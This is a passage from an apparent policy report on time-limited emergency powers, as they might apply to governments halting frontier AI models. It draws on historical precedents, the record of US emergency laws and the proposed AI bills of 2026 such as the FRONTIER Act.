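A megaproject requires more evidence, because the case for it depends on what rivals are doing as well as what a model can do. Legislators would need to know how confident intelligence agencies were about a rival's progress, what the project would cost and who would control the resulting AI. They would also need to hear from advisers who opposed the project. The public could not hear from the opposing advisers before Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb.

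The disclosure timetable for a halt would not suit a megaproject. If a legislature learned of a mistaken halt on day 30, it could still demand that officials lift it, but if it learned of a megaproject after a year, the government might already have signed the contracts, moved the researchers and trained the first models. Officials should therefore disclose the project's existence, purpose and expected cost before they commit to it, even if they keep its research secret for much longer.

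## How would a time-limited emergency power with later justification work?

A law could let officials issue an emergency order immediately on two conditions. The order would lapse on a set date unless somebody renewed it (a sunset), and officials would have to give reasons and evidence for it after issuing it (later justification). Lutnick's order against Anthropic had no sunset. It applied "until further notice" and, although it became public within hours, lasted until he chose to withdraw it.

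### Dictators, princes and Lincoln

The Roman Republic had a power of this kind for about three hundred years. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) writes that the Senate could ask the two consuls, who governed for a year at a time, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator held power for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He could put people to death, but he depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war.

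Under the Roman rule, those who declared an emergency could not use the powers it created. In June 2026, one small group both judged the danger from Fable and decided what to do about it. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending is closer to the Roman rule, because the Treasury Secretary must also approve each programme (Federal Reserve (2015)).

John Locke defended an emergency power with no time limit. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he called it prerogative, the power to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against the law. He thought rulers needed it because legislatures are slow, do not always sit and cannot foresee everything. For example, an official may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke saw that good rulers could be dangerous because worse successors would cite their acts as precedents.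 If a ruler abused his prerogative and the legislature could meet only when he summoned it, Locke thought there was "no judge on earth" between the ruler and the legislature. The people could then only "appeal to heaven", which meant revolt.

Abraham Lincoln acted without Congress at the start of the American Civil War, then asked it to judge what he had done. When the war began in April 1861, Congress was not due to meet until December, according to the Library of Congress's *Lincoln's Message to Congress*. Lincoln called out the militia, blockaded Southern ports, redirected public money and let his commanding general suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court decide whether a detention is lawful. On 15 April he summoned Congress for 4 July, which gave him about eleven weeks to act alone.

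When Congress met, Lincoln said he had taken some of these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. But in his *Message to Congress in Special Session*, he argued that he had broken no law by suspending habeas corpus, because the Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion without specifying who may order it. Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in May that only Congress could.

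On 6 August 1861 the U.S. Congress declared Lincoln's orders about the army, navy and militia as valid as if it had authorised them beforehand. The clause did not mention habeas corpus, and Congress did not pass a broader law giving officials immunity until 1863. Lincoln had explained himself publicly and asked for approval, which Locke's prince never had to do. But the country was already at war, and members could hardly have voted to undo the call for troops, which shows why later approval is a weak check on decisions that nobody can reverse.

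### Should officials break the law openly?

In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) turned this history into a theory. He thought officials in a real emergency would do whatever they considered necessary, whether or not it was legal. If the law made an exception for them, the exception would probably outlast the crisis and spread to ordinary cases. Gross therefore wanted to keep the law strict. He argued that an official who believes an emergency requires breaking the law should do so, admit it openly and ask the public or its representatives for approval.

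Gross's main example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall and will not say where. He expected the police to torture her, but he did not want a law that permitted torture. Afterwards, the public could reject what the police did, and the officers might then lose their jobs, go to prison or owe damages. The public could also approve, for instance through a pardon or a law protecting the officers from lawsuits. Since officials can't be sure of approval, they should be less willing to break the law for a minor danger.

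Captain George Little took this risk without meaning to. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered it to seize ships coming from them as well, and Little captured one that was flying the Danish flag. In 1804 the Supreme Court applied the law as Congress had written it and held that the President's order could not make the seizure legal. Little had to pay damages, but Congress reimbursed him three years later, so he did not bear the cost of following orders.

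Locke assumed that people silently approve of good uses of prerogative in general. Gross asks for explicit approval of a particular act, which is a much stronger check. But he acknowledges that when a government breaks the law, it may teach citizens and its own staff to do the same. Ackerman adds that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue could stir up public fear to win approval.

The theory also depends on officials admitting that they acted illegally, which they rarely need to do. Even Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross treats as a forerunner, used a private letter to admit that buying Louisiana from France went beyond the Constitution. Congress has since given presidents so many broad powers that their lawyers can usually find one to cite. Lutnick cited export rules and did not admit to acting illegally. Gross's theory would have applied to the June order only if officials had agreed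 that it was illegal, and it could not apply to an order they kept secret.

### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman wants emergency powers to be legal but harder to keep the longer they last. He designed his plan for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when a government might detain people without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. After that, each extension would need a vote, and the required majority would rise. The table applies his percentages to the US Congress, assuming every member votes.

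| Period | Approval needed | Senate (100) | House (435) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Each further two months | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Ackerman argues in The American Prospect that a government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers mildly from the start. He cares about this incentive and isn't committed to the exact figures. The plan also makes it easier for legislators to change their minds. They can vote for the emergency when people are most afraid, then say a few months later that they have supported it twice and that this is enough.

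The same rule gives officials a stronger motive to hide their mistakes, because an embarrassing fact could lose them the next vote. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document. The committees would decide how much to tell other legislators and the public. After the emergency, another opposition-led inquiry would have to publish its findings within a year. This oversight would directly reduce the executive's advantage in information, which is the source of its real authority in Aghion and Tirole's theory.

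Ackerman accepts that elaborate emergency procedures may tempt officials to use them in lesser crises. His plan has another weakness for AI. Fear usually fades after a terrorist attack, but a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is as dangerous in the eighth month as on the first day. By then, 21 senators could end a halt, so a rich company would need to persuade only 21 people. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for a similar fault, because it allows only a 90-day emergency and one 60-day extension, even if the danger lasts longer. The best solution is probably to use the first few months to pass an ordinary law that deals with the danger without emergency powers.

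### Six laws already in force

Congress and the British Parliament have written several laws that let officials act first and explain later. The War Powers Resolution covers military action that Congress has not approved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers spying on suspected foreign agents, normally with a secret court's permission. A covert-action finding is a president's written approval for an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The National Emergencies Act lets a president declare an emergency and use special powers found in other laws. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary regulations.

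| Law | Trigger | First deadline | Expiry | Who renews | What officials must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | The President sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval | Report to Congress within 48 hours | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw safely | Congress | The circumstances, legal authority, and expected scope and duration |
| FISA emergency surveillance | The Attorney General finds that there is no time to get a court order | Tell a judge at once and apply within 7 days | 7 days, or sooner if the judge refuses | A judge, for up to 90 days or, for some foreign targets, up to a year | The facts behind the suspicion, to the judge |
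| Covert-action finding | The President finds an operation necessary for foreign policy and important to national security | Written finding within 48 hours; normally notice to Congress before the operation starts | None | Nobody has to | The finding, to the intelligence committees or sometimes only a few leaders |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | The Fed's Board finds "unusual and exigent circumstances" and the Treasury Secretary approves | Report to Congress within 7 days | A date the Board chooses | The Board | The justification, amounts and terms; borrowers' names later |
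| Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | An emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may not be enough | Put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable | 7 days after that unless both Houses approve; 30 days at most | Ministers, by making new regulations for Parliament to approve | The nature of the emergency and a declaration that the regulations meet the Act's conditions |
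| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The President declares an emergency | Send the declaration to Congress immediately | One year | The President, by giving notice | The declaration, the powers used and the spending |

Whether officials have respected these limits is a separate question, but the texts already differ in ways that would matter for AI.

### Who starts the clock, and what does silence do?

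Officials who control when a deadline starts can stretch it. The War Powers Resolution guards against this by counting its 60 days from the date a report was due, even if the President never sends one. In Britain the seven days begin only when ministers put the regulations before Parliament, but the 30-day limit runs from the day ministers make the regulations. A government might also let an emergency expire and immediately declare another. Ackerman would prevent this by requiring the same majority for the new emergency that the old one had reached, then gradually lowering the requirement.

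For AI, the clock should start when a company receives an instruction, whatever officials call it. If only formal orders counted, the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 would not have started it. The law could also let the company start the clock by notifying a court or a congressional committee. That would help a company that objected to the instruction, but it would not help the public if the company had accepted a favour in return for its silence.

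Under most of these laws, the power ends if nobody votes, at least on paper. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends unless the President renews it, but renewal doesn't require Congress's approval. If the President objects to ending an emergency, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so 34 senators can keep the emergency going, whereas 21 can end one at the last stage of Ackerman's plan.

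A power that ends by default is generally safer, because legislators who want to keep it must say so publicly. The exception is an order that prevents irreversible harm. If an order stops a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, a single missed vote could let the company release them permanently. A law could let a judge extend such an order for a few days if the legislature has not voted.

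### What should the justification contain, and who should read it?

A justification is most useful if officials write it before they know the outcome. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a president who approves an operation orally must have the decision recorded at the time and put into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding can't approve anything that has already happened. It must name the agencies taking part and specify whether outsiders will help. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures on exercise of loan authority* requires the Fed to include what it knows about the value of the collateral when it reports an emergency loan.

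The equivalent for an AI halt would describe the finding and include every relevant test result, even the reassuring ones. It would also cite the legal provision, explain why weaker measures were not enough and state what the company must do to get the order lifted. Anthropic received almost none of this on 12 June. Officials could have written most of it within two days, since they needed the same information to decide.

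Whoever reads the justification must also be able to act if it is bad. A FISA judge can end emergency surveillance by refusing the application, but normally hears only from the government because the target must not find out. A company under a halt already knows about it, so a judge could hear both sides in a closed courtroom. This would protect the evidence while still letting the company challenge it.

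Congressional leaders who receive a covert-action finding have no such power to stop the operation. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit the finding to eight leaders from both parties. Within 180 days, the president must show it to the full intelligence committees or give new written reasons for withholding it. Meanwhile, the U.S. Code requires the president to tell every committee member that a restricted finding exists and to describe it in general terms. In Pozen's terms, this makes the secret shallower, at least for the committees. The same rule would suit AI decisions whose details are too dangerous to share widely.

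### What happens if the justification fails?

The War Powers Resolution requires the President to withdraw the forces but sets no penalty for refusing. FISA has a more practical remedy. If a judge never approves the surveillance, the government generally can't use what it learned as evidence, and may use information about Americans only with their consent or if it indicates a threat of death or serious injury (FindLaw). A similar rule for AI could stop officials from keeping or passing on technical information obtained from a company through an unjustified order.

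Gross would make the official personally liable, at least until the public decided otherwise. No official could repay the losses from halting a major AI model, though personal liability might work for a captain who seized one ship. Ackerman would instead use public money to compensate innocent people detained during the emergency. Compensating companies similarly would make officials consider the cost of a halt. It might also make them hesitate in a real emergency, so the government could reasonably pay only for halts that a review found unjustified, and perhaps only part of the loss.

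### Harm before the review and hindsight after it

Some harm from a halt is permanent even if the review comes quickly, and money can make up for only part of it. A small company whose only product depends on the model may fail within weeks. A developer with a two-month lead could lose it to a rival during a two-month halt. Hospitals or banks that were using the model to find flaws in their systems might suffer attacks it would have helped prevent.

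Legislators can reduce the risk by restricting what officials may do alone. For instance, officials could suspend access to a model during the first week, but not order the model's deletion or give it to the armed forces. Rome's ban on offensive wars similarly kept the dictator from making a decision that his successors could not reverse. An emergency power of this kind should not authorise a megaproject either, because the results would remain after the power had expired.

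Hindsight can also make a good decision look bad. Suppose officials have sound evidence of a 10% chance that a model will cause $50 billion of damage, and halting the model would cost $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so they should halt the model. But in nine cases out of ten, reviewers will find that the model would have done no harm and that the halt wasted $1 billion. Officials who ignore the same warning will usually see no damage, and may look wise. If reviewers punish officials for halting in those nine cases, later officials will wait too long to act.

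To be fair, reviewers should therefore ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence officials had, and consider compensation separately. They should also ask what officials could have found out in the time available. Otherwise, officials could excuse almost any mistake by not investigating. The reviewers would need to see the secret evidence. Without the results of the NSA's reported test of Mythos, they might blame officials for an alarm in June that those results had justified.

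## Do time limits and later justification hold in practice?

US presidents usually file the reports that emergency laws require, but they have often found ways around the time limits. The longest records come from the National Emergencies Act and the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in the 1970s because it thought presidents had gained too much power.

### Emergencies that last for decades

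In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the bank runs of 1933, as Becky Little recounts on the History channel's website. Three years later Congress passed the National Emergencies Act so that old emergencies would end unless a president renewed them.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 2026. Of those still in force in June, 24 were more than ten years old. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 51 emergencies were active by 5 November. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis and has lasted 47 years.

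Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. President Trump declared 11 in the first 13 months of his second term.

Congress has ended only one emergency, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023, and President Biden had already planned to end it the next month. Presidents have ended about 30. The one-year limit formally ended an emergency about Russian uranium in 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property. Four others, including the 2009 swine flu emergency, apparently lapsed because nobody renewed them. The limit therefore ends emergencies that presidents no longer care about, but it has rarely, if ever, taken away a power that a president wanted to keep.

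Renewing a national emergency requires very little explanation. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The reason given in the 2024 notice was that "the terrorist threat continues" (reproduced by Counsel Stack). A reader could not tell from this which powers the government still needed or why ordinary laws were not enough.

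Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, who can remain dangerous for decades. The age of the emergencies is therefore weaker evidence of abuse than it seems. But if a danger lasts that long, Congress has plenty of time to pass an ordinary law about it.

An end date in one law does little if officials can keep the same rules in force under another. Congress gave its main export-control law an end date, and when the law lapsed, presidents declared emergencies to continue the export rules. The Brennan Center lists six of these declarations. In August 2025, Trump renewed the latest, from August 2001, seven years after Congress had given most of the rules a permanent basis. Lutnick used the same body of rules against Anthropic in June 2026.

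### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the President's signature. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made this impossible. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States after his student visa expired, but the House of Representatives voted to overrule them, as an immigration law permitted. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the President. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so the President can now veto an attempt to end an emergency.

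The change decided the outcome in 2019. Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended it within a month. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

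Congress itself has also weakened the limits. The Act tells both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for decades they ignored this requirement. In March 2025 House leaders wanted to avoid a vote on the emergencies behind new tariffs. The Act set a deadline for the vote in calendar days, so the House passed a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days.

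### The 60-day limit on wars

Presidents have a better record of reporting military action. They sent Congress more than 120 unclassified reports under the War Powers Resolution between 1973 and July 2025, according to *Methodology*, by New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. The center found that presidents have mostly met the duty to report, but the reports are often ambiguous and sometimes incomplete. Even a vague report prevents the deepest kind of secrecy, because Congress learns that the operation exists.

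The 60-day limit has worked much less well, because presidents interpret the words that decide whether it applies. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations in Libya for more than seven months. His administration said these were not "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk. Members of Congress sued both presidents, but courts dismissed the cases. Defense One (2026) notes that federal judges have long avoided such disputes, especially when the plaintiffs are legislators.

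The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the limit again. Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. He ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and on 1 May he wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" and that he therefore did not need their approval. NOTUS (2026) reported that the letter did not announce a withdrawal, and that American forces and a naval blockade remained in place. According to PBS (2026), the letter also said the threat from Iran was still significant.

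Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that the clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire. Democrats replied that a blockade is a hostile act. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejected the administration's argument. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reported that ending the hostilities on paper effectively reset the clock. If that is allowed, a president could fight for 59 days, pause and begin again.

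The lawyer Tess Bridgeman told a Brookings session that the administration had filed a second report at the 60-day mark, admitting that hostilities had begun on 28 February. Earlier presidents had avoided such admissions. The limit may also have had some influence, since the shooting stopped more than three weeks before the deadline, but a president has many other reasons to want a ceasefire.

Attempts in Congress to stop the war failed early in the year, when resolutions on Iran and Venezuela were both defeated. Trump could have vetoed the Iran resolution even if it had passed. Fortune (2026) concluded that the War Powers Resolution had not been a working check on presidents.

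### A sunset on a secret programme

The Patriot Act of 2001 had much stronger sunset clauses, because its temporary powers would end unless Congress passed a new law. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it then renewed repeatedly, once for only 90 days.

Section 215, one of the two, let the government obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Before Congress voted to renew it in 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified explanation for members. The House intelligence committee did not pass the explanation on to other members, and as a result many voted without knowing the power's most important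 use.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme's existence. An independent federal board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. The power was due to expire on 1 June, and its supporters could not win another simple extension. The power lapsed for a day or two until Congress passed a law that restored it but banned bulk collection.

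The power expired again in March 2020, after an official inquiry found serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former Trump adviser. This time Congress did not renew it, but the FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

This is probably the most instructive case for confidential AI reports. The deadline had little effect while most legislators did not know about the programme. Once they knew, it gave critics leverage, because the power would expire unless Congress renewed it. Legislators learned of the programme through an illegal leak, not through the review Congress had designed. If the executive circle halted AI models under a similar law and told only a few committee members how it was using its power, the other members might keep renewing it just as readily.

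### How much can a court do?

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Court treated this as separate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

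The ruling shows that judges will sometimes stop a president from claiming more power than an emergency law gives. Unlike the legislators who sued over wars, one of the plaintiffs, the educational toy company Learning Resources, could show a direct loss because it had to pay the tariffs. An AI company or one of its customers could also show a direct loss after a halt.

But the courts were slow. A trade court had ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. By the final decision, it had taken in more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of that decision, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

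The Court also left the emergency declarations in place. Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits on 24 March, about a month after the ruling. Judges can more easily decide what a law allows than whether a danger is real, especially if the evidence is secret.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In the published version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the figure was 75%. These are relative increases and don't mean that most emergencies end in dictatorship. If the ordinary risk of erosion were 4% a year, a 59% increase would raise it to about 6.4%.

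The main difficulty, reflected in the title of the first version, is that a state of emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline, a cause of further decline, or both. Terrorism or a failed coup can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose researchers observe sound democracies for a total of 800 years and fragile ones for 200. With or without an emergency, the risk of erosion is 2% a year in sound democracies and 10% in fragile ones. Sound democracies are under an emergency in 10% of years and fragile ones in 30%.

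| | Years observed | Expected cases of erosion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an emergency | 140 | 7.6 | 5.4% |
| No emergency | 860 | 28.4 | 3.3% |

Erosion would be 64% more common under emergencies, even though the emergencies caused none of it. Researchers can adjust for measurable signs of fragility, such as poverty or past coups, but not for a leader's hidden intentions.

Leaders can also erode democracy without declaring an emergency. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government combined formal emergency powers with a series of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would miss much of this, as well as any secret emergencies.

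About nine in ten countries have emergency rules in their constitutions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these rules in *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect* (2018). They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected stronger powers to save lives, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

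This design has an advantage over Lührmann and Rooney's, since a leader's desire for more power doesn't cause earthquakes. But countries don't receive their constitutions at random. A country with weak institutions may write generous emergency powers into its constitution and also build houses poorly, in which case the powers would not have caused the extra deaths.

The pandemic offered another test, since it reached nearly every country within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted about a hundred governments that declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020. Others closed schools and businesses under ordinary health laws, so a declaration is a poor guide to what a government did. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues examined what governments did in 144 countries. They found no sign that governments that violated democratic standards, for example by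 restricting the press, had lower death rates. Governments that censor the press may also hide deaths, but that would lower their reported death rates, so it would not explain this result.

These studies give some reason to fear broad emergency powers. But they cover whole states of emergency, in which governments may detain people, ban protests or postpone elections, so they provide little evidence about a halt to one company's AI model.

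### Which powers ended on time?

The table compares some temporary powers by what had to happen for each to continue.

| Power | What had to happen for it to continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The President publishes a notice each year | Dozens have lasted for more than a decade |
| Turkey's emergency after the coup attempt of 2016 | Parliament votes every three months | Parliament renewed it seven times, and it ended after two years |
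| France's emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 | Parliament passes an extension | Parliament extended it six times, then put many of the powers into ordinary law |
| Protect America Act (2007), on surveillance | Congress passes a new law within six months | It lapsed after a 15-day extension, and Congress passed a broader law five months later |
| Bombing of Cambodia | Congress pays for it after 15 August 1973 | It stopped that day |
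| US operation in Somalia | Congress pays for it after 31 March 1994 | Nearly all the troops left that month |
| The Treasury's bank rescue fund of 2008 | Congress passes a new law within two years | New spending commitments ended on time in October 2010 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act (2020) | Ministers and Parliament extend it beyond two years | Most of the temporary powers expired in March 2022 |

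In all the cases that ended on time, the executive needed somebody else's agreement to continue. But requiring a vote was not enough. In Turkey, the governing party and its allies had a majority in parliament, and during the emergency the country held a referendum that greatly increased the president's powers. The French parliament was freer but also kept approving renewals. Ackerman proposes requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal, which might have stopped the Turkish renewals, but no country has tried his full scheme.

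In most of the successful cases, the government also wanted the power less by the time it expired. Banks had recovered by 2010, and Britain had vaccines by 2022. President Clinton had already chosen the date for leaving Somalia before Congress wrote it into law. These powers may have ended even without the deadlines.

Cambodia is the best evidence that a deadline can stop an unwilling president. Richard Nixon vetoed an earlier bill that would have cut off the money immediately, then accepted the August deadline because Congress had attached it to funds the government needed. But this is one case, and the Watergate scandal had already weakened him.

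Congress would also find it hard to end an AI halt by withholding funds, because an order to a company costs the government almost nothing. A megaproject that depended on public funds would be easier to stop. If private companies paid for the project, Congress would need a different kind of deadline, such as an end date for its legal permission to operate.

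## What emergency powers over AI are proposed, and what would they have changed?

Congress has never passed a law specifically for halting AI models, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to use export rules against Anthropic in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would create a power to halt them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the June order, describes its procedure for emergency orders in enough detail to work out how Anthropic would have fared under it.

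### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four colleagues on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive companies' confidential reports.

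A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The summaries would be due every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepted. Within the department, only staff with a specific need to know could read them, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Most of these officials are elected, and many belong to the party opposing the President, so an administration would struggle to restrict a summary to a few people.

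The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have 72 hours to report it. From 2028, Congress would get an anonymised annual report on incidents but not on the internal-use summaries.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by the Under Secretary, with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, on any information, such as a phone call from a rival company.

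The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and would take effect as soon as the company received it. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

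To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to replace the provisional order with a final one, based on a written finding that set out the facts. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. A restriction could therefore last 135 days before its first renewal. Ackerman's plan would have required the votes of at least 60% of legislators by then, whereas the FRONTIER Act never requires a vote.

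The company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The company could see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to prove that the evidence was adequate. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would judge whether that proof was good enough. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

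During those first 45 days, the main outside check would therefore be Congress. The Secretary would have three days to send each order and the reasons for it to four committees. Together the committees have well over a hundred members, whereas only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb in 1944.

The public would learn less. Section 8 requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and to justify any redactions, but it sets no deadline and does not cover provisional orders. The Secretary would therefore have to publish a decision to lift a provisional order after three weeks, but would not have to publish anything if the order ran for the full 45 days. This would give an official who wanted to avoid publicity a reason to keep a model switched off for longer than necessary.

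### The revised version

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would still let the government block dangerous models and would still rely on independent verifiers, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The clearest change is that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on AI companies' transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called this part of the bill controversial. Under the revised version, California's emergency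 office could continue to receive its own reports, which would be a useful safeguard if the Commerce Department ignored a warning.

The revision also lost its main Republican supporter, Obernolte. He is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

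### Licences, resident evaluators and judges

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). According to Hashim and colleagues, his bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would seldom need an emergency order against a new model, because it would stay off the market until they approved it. But the public might not notice a refusal, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

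Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the rules for that approach were still unpublished in October. A licensing law would at least make the rules public, though people might still not learn which models officials had refused.

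The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's testing centre could also require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow.

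Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce officials' dependence on what companies choose to tell them. But the Secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might have to halt models without the evaluators who could show whether a halt was necessary.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on private verifiers. Commenting on a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. It also warned that a testing requirement is effective only if the testing centre can keep up with new models. The Commerce Department's centre could hardly do that on $10 million a year.

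In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the one already before Congress. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that made it harder to repeat the June order.

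Going to court first can be quick, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side. On 12 June, more than four hours passed between the government's demand and Lutnick's letter, which might have been enough time to find a judge. The judge would probably have asked for Amazon's findings in writing. A greater risk than delay is that a judge without technical staff might misunderstand a sound warning and leave a dangerous model running.

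### Powers in Europe and Britain

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may hold talks with the company first, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers in them binding. Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction, so a company might have to persuade the Commission or the EU's courts to lift it.

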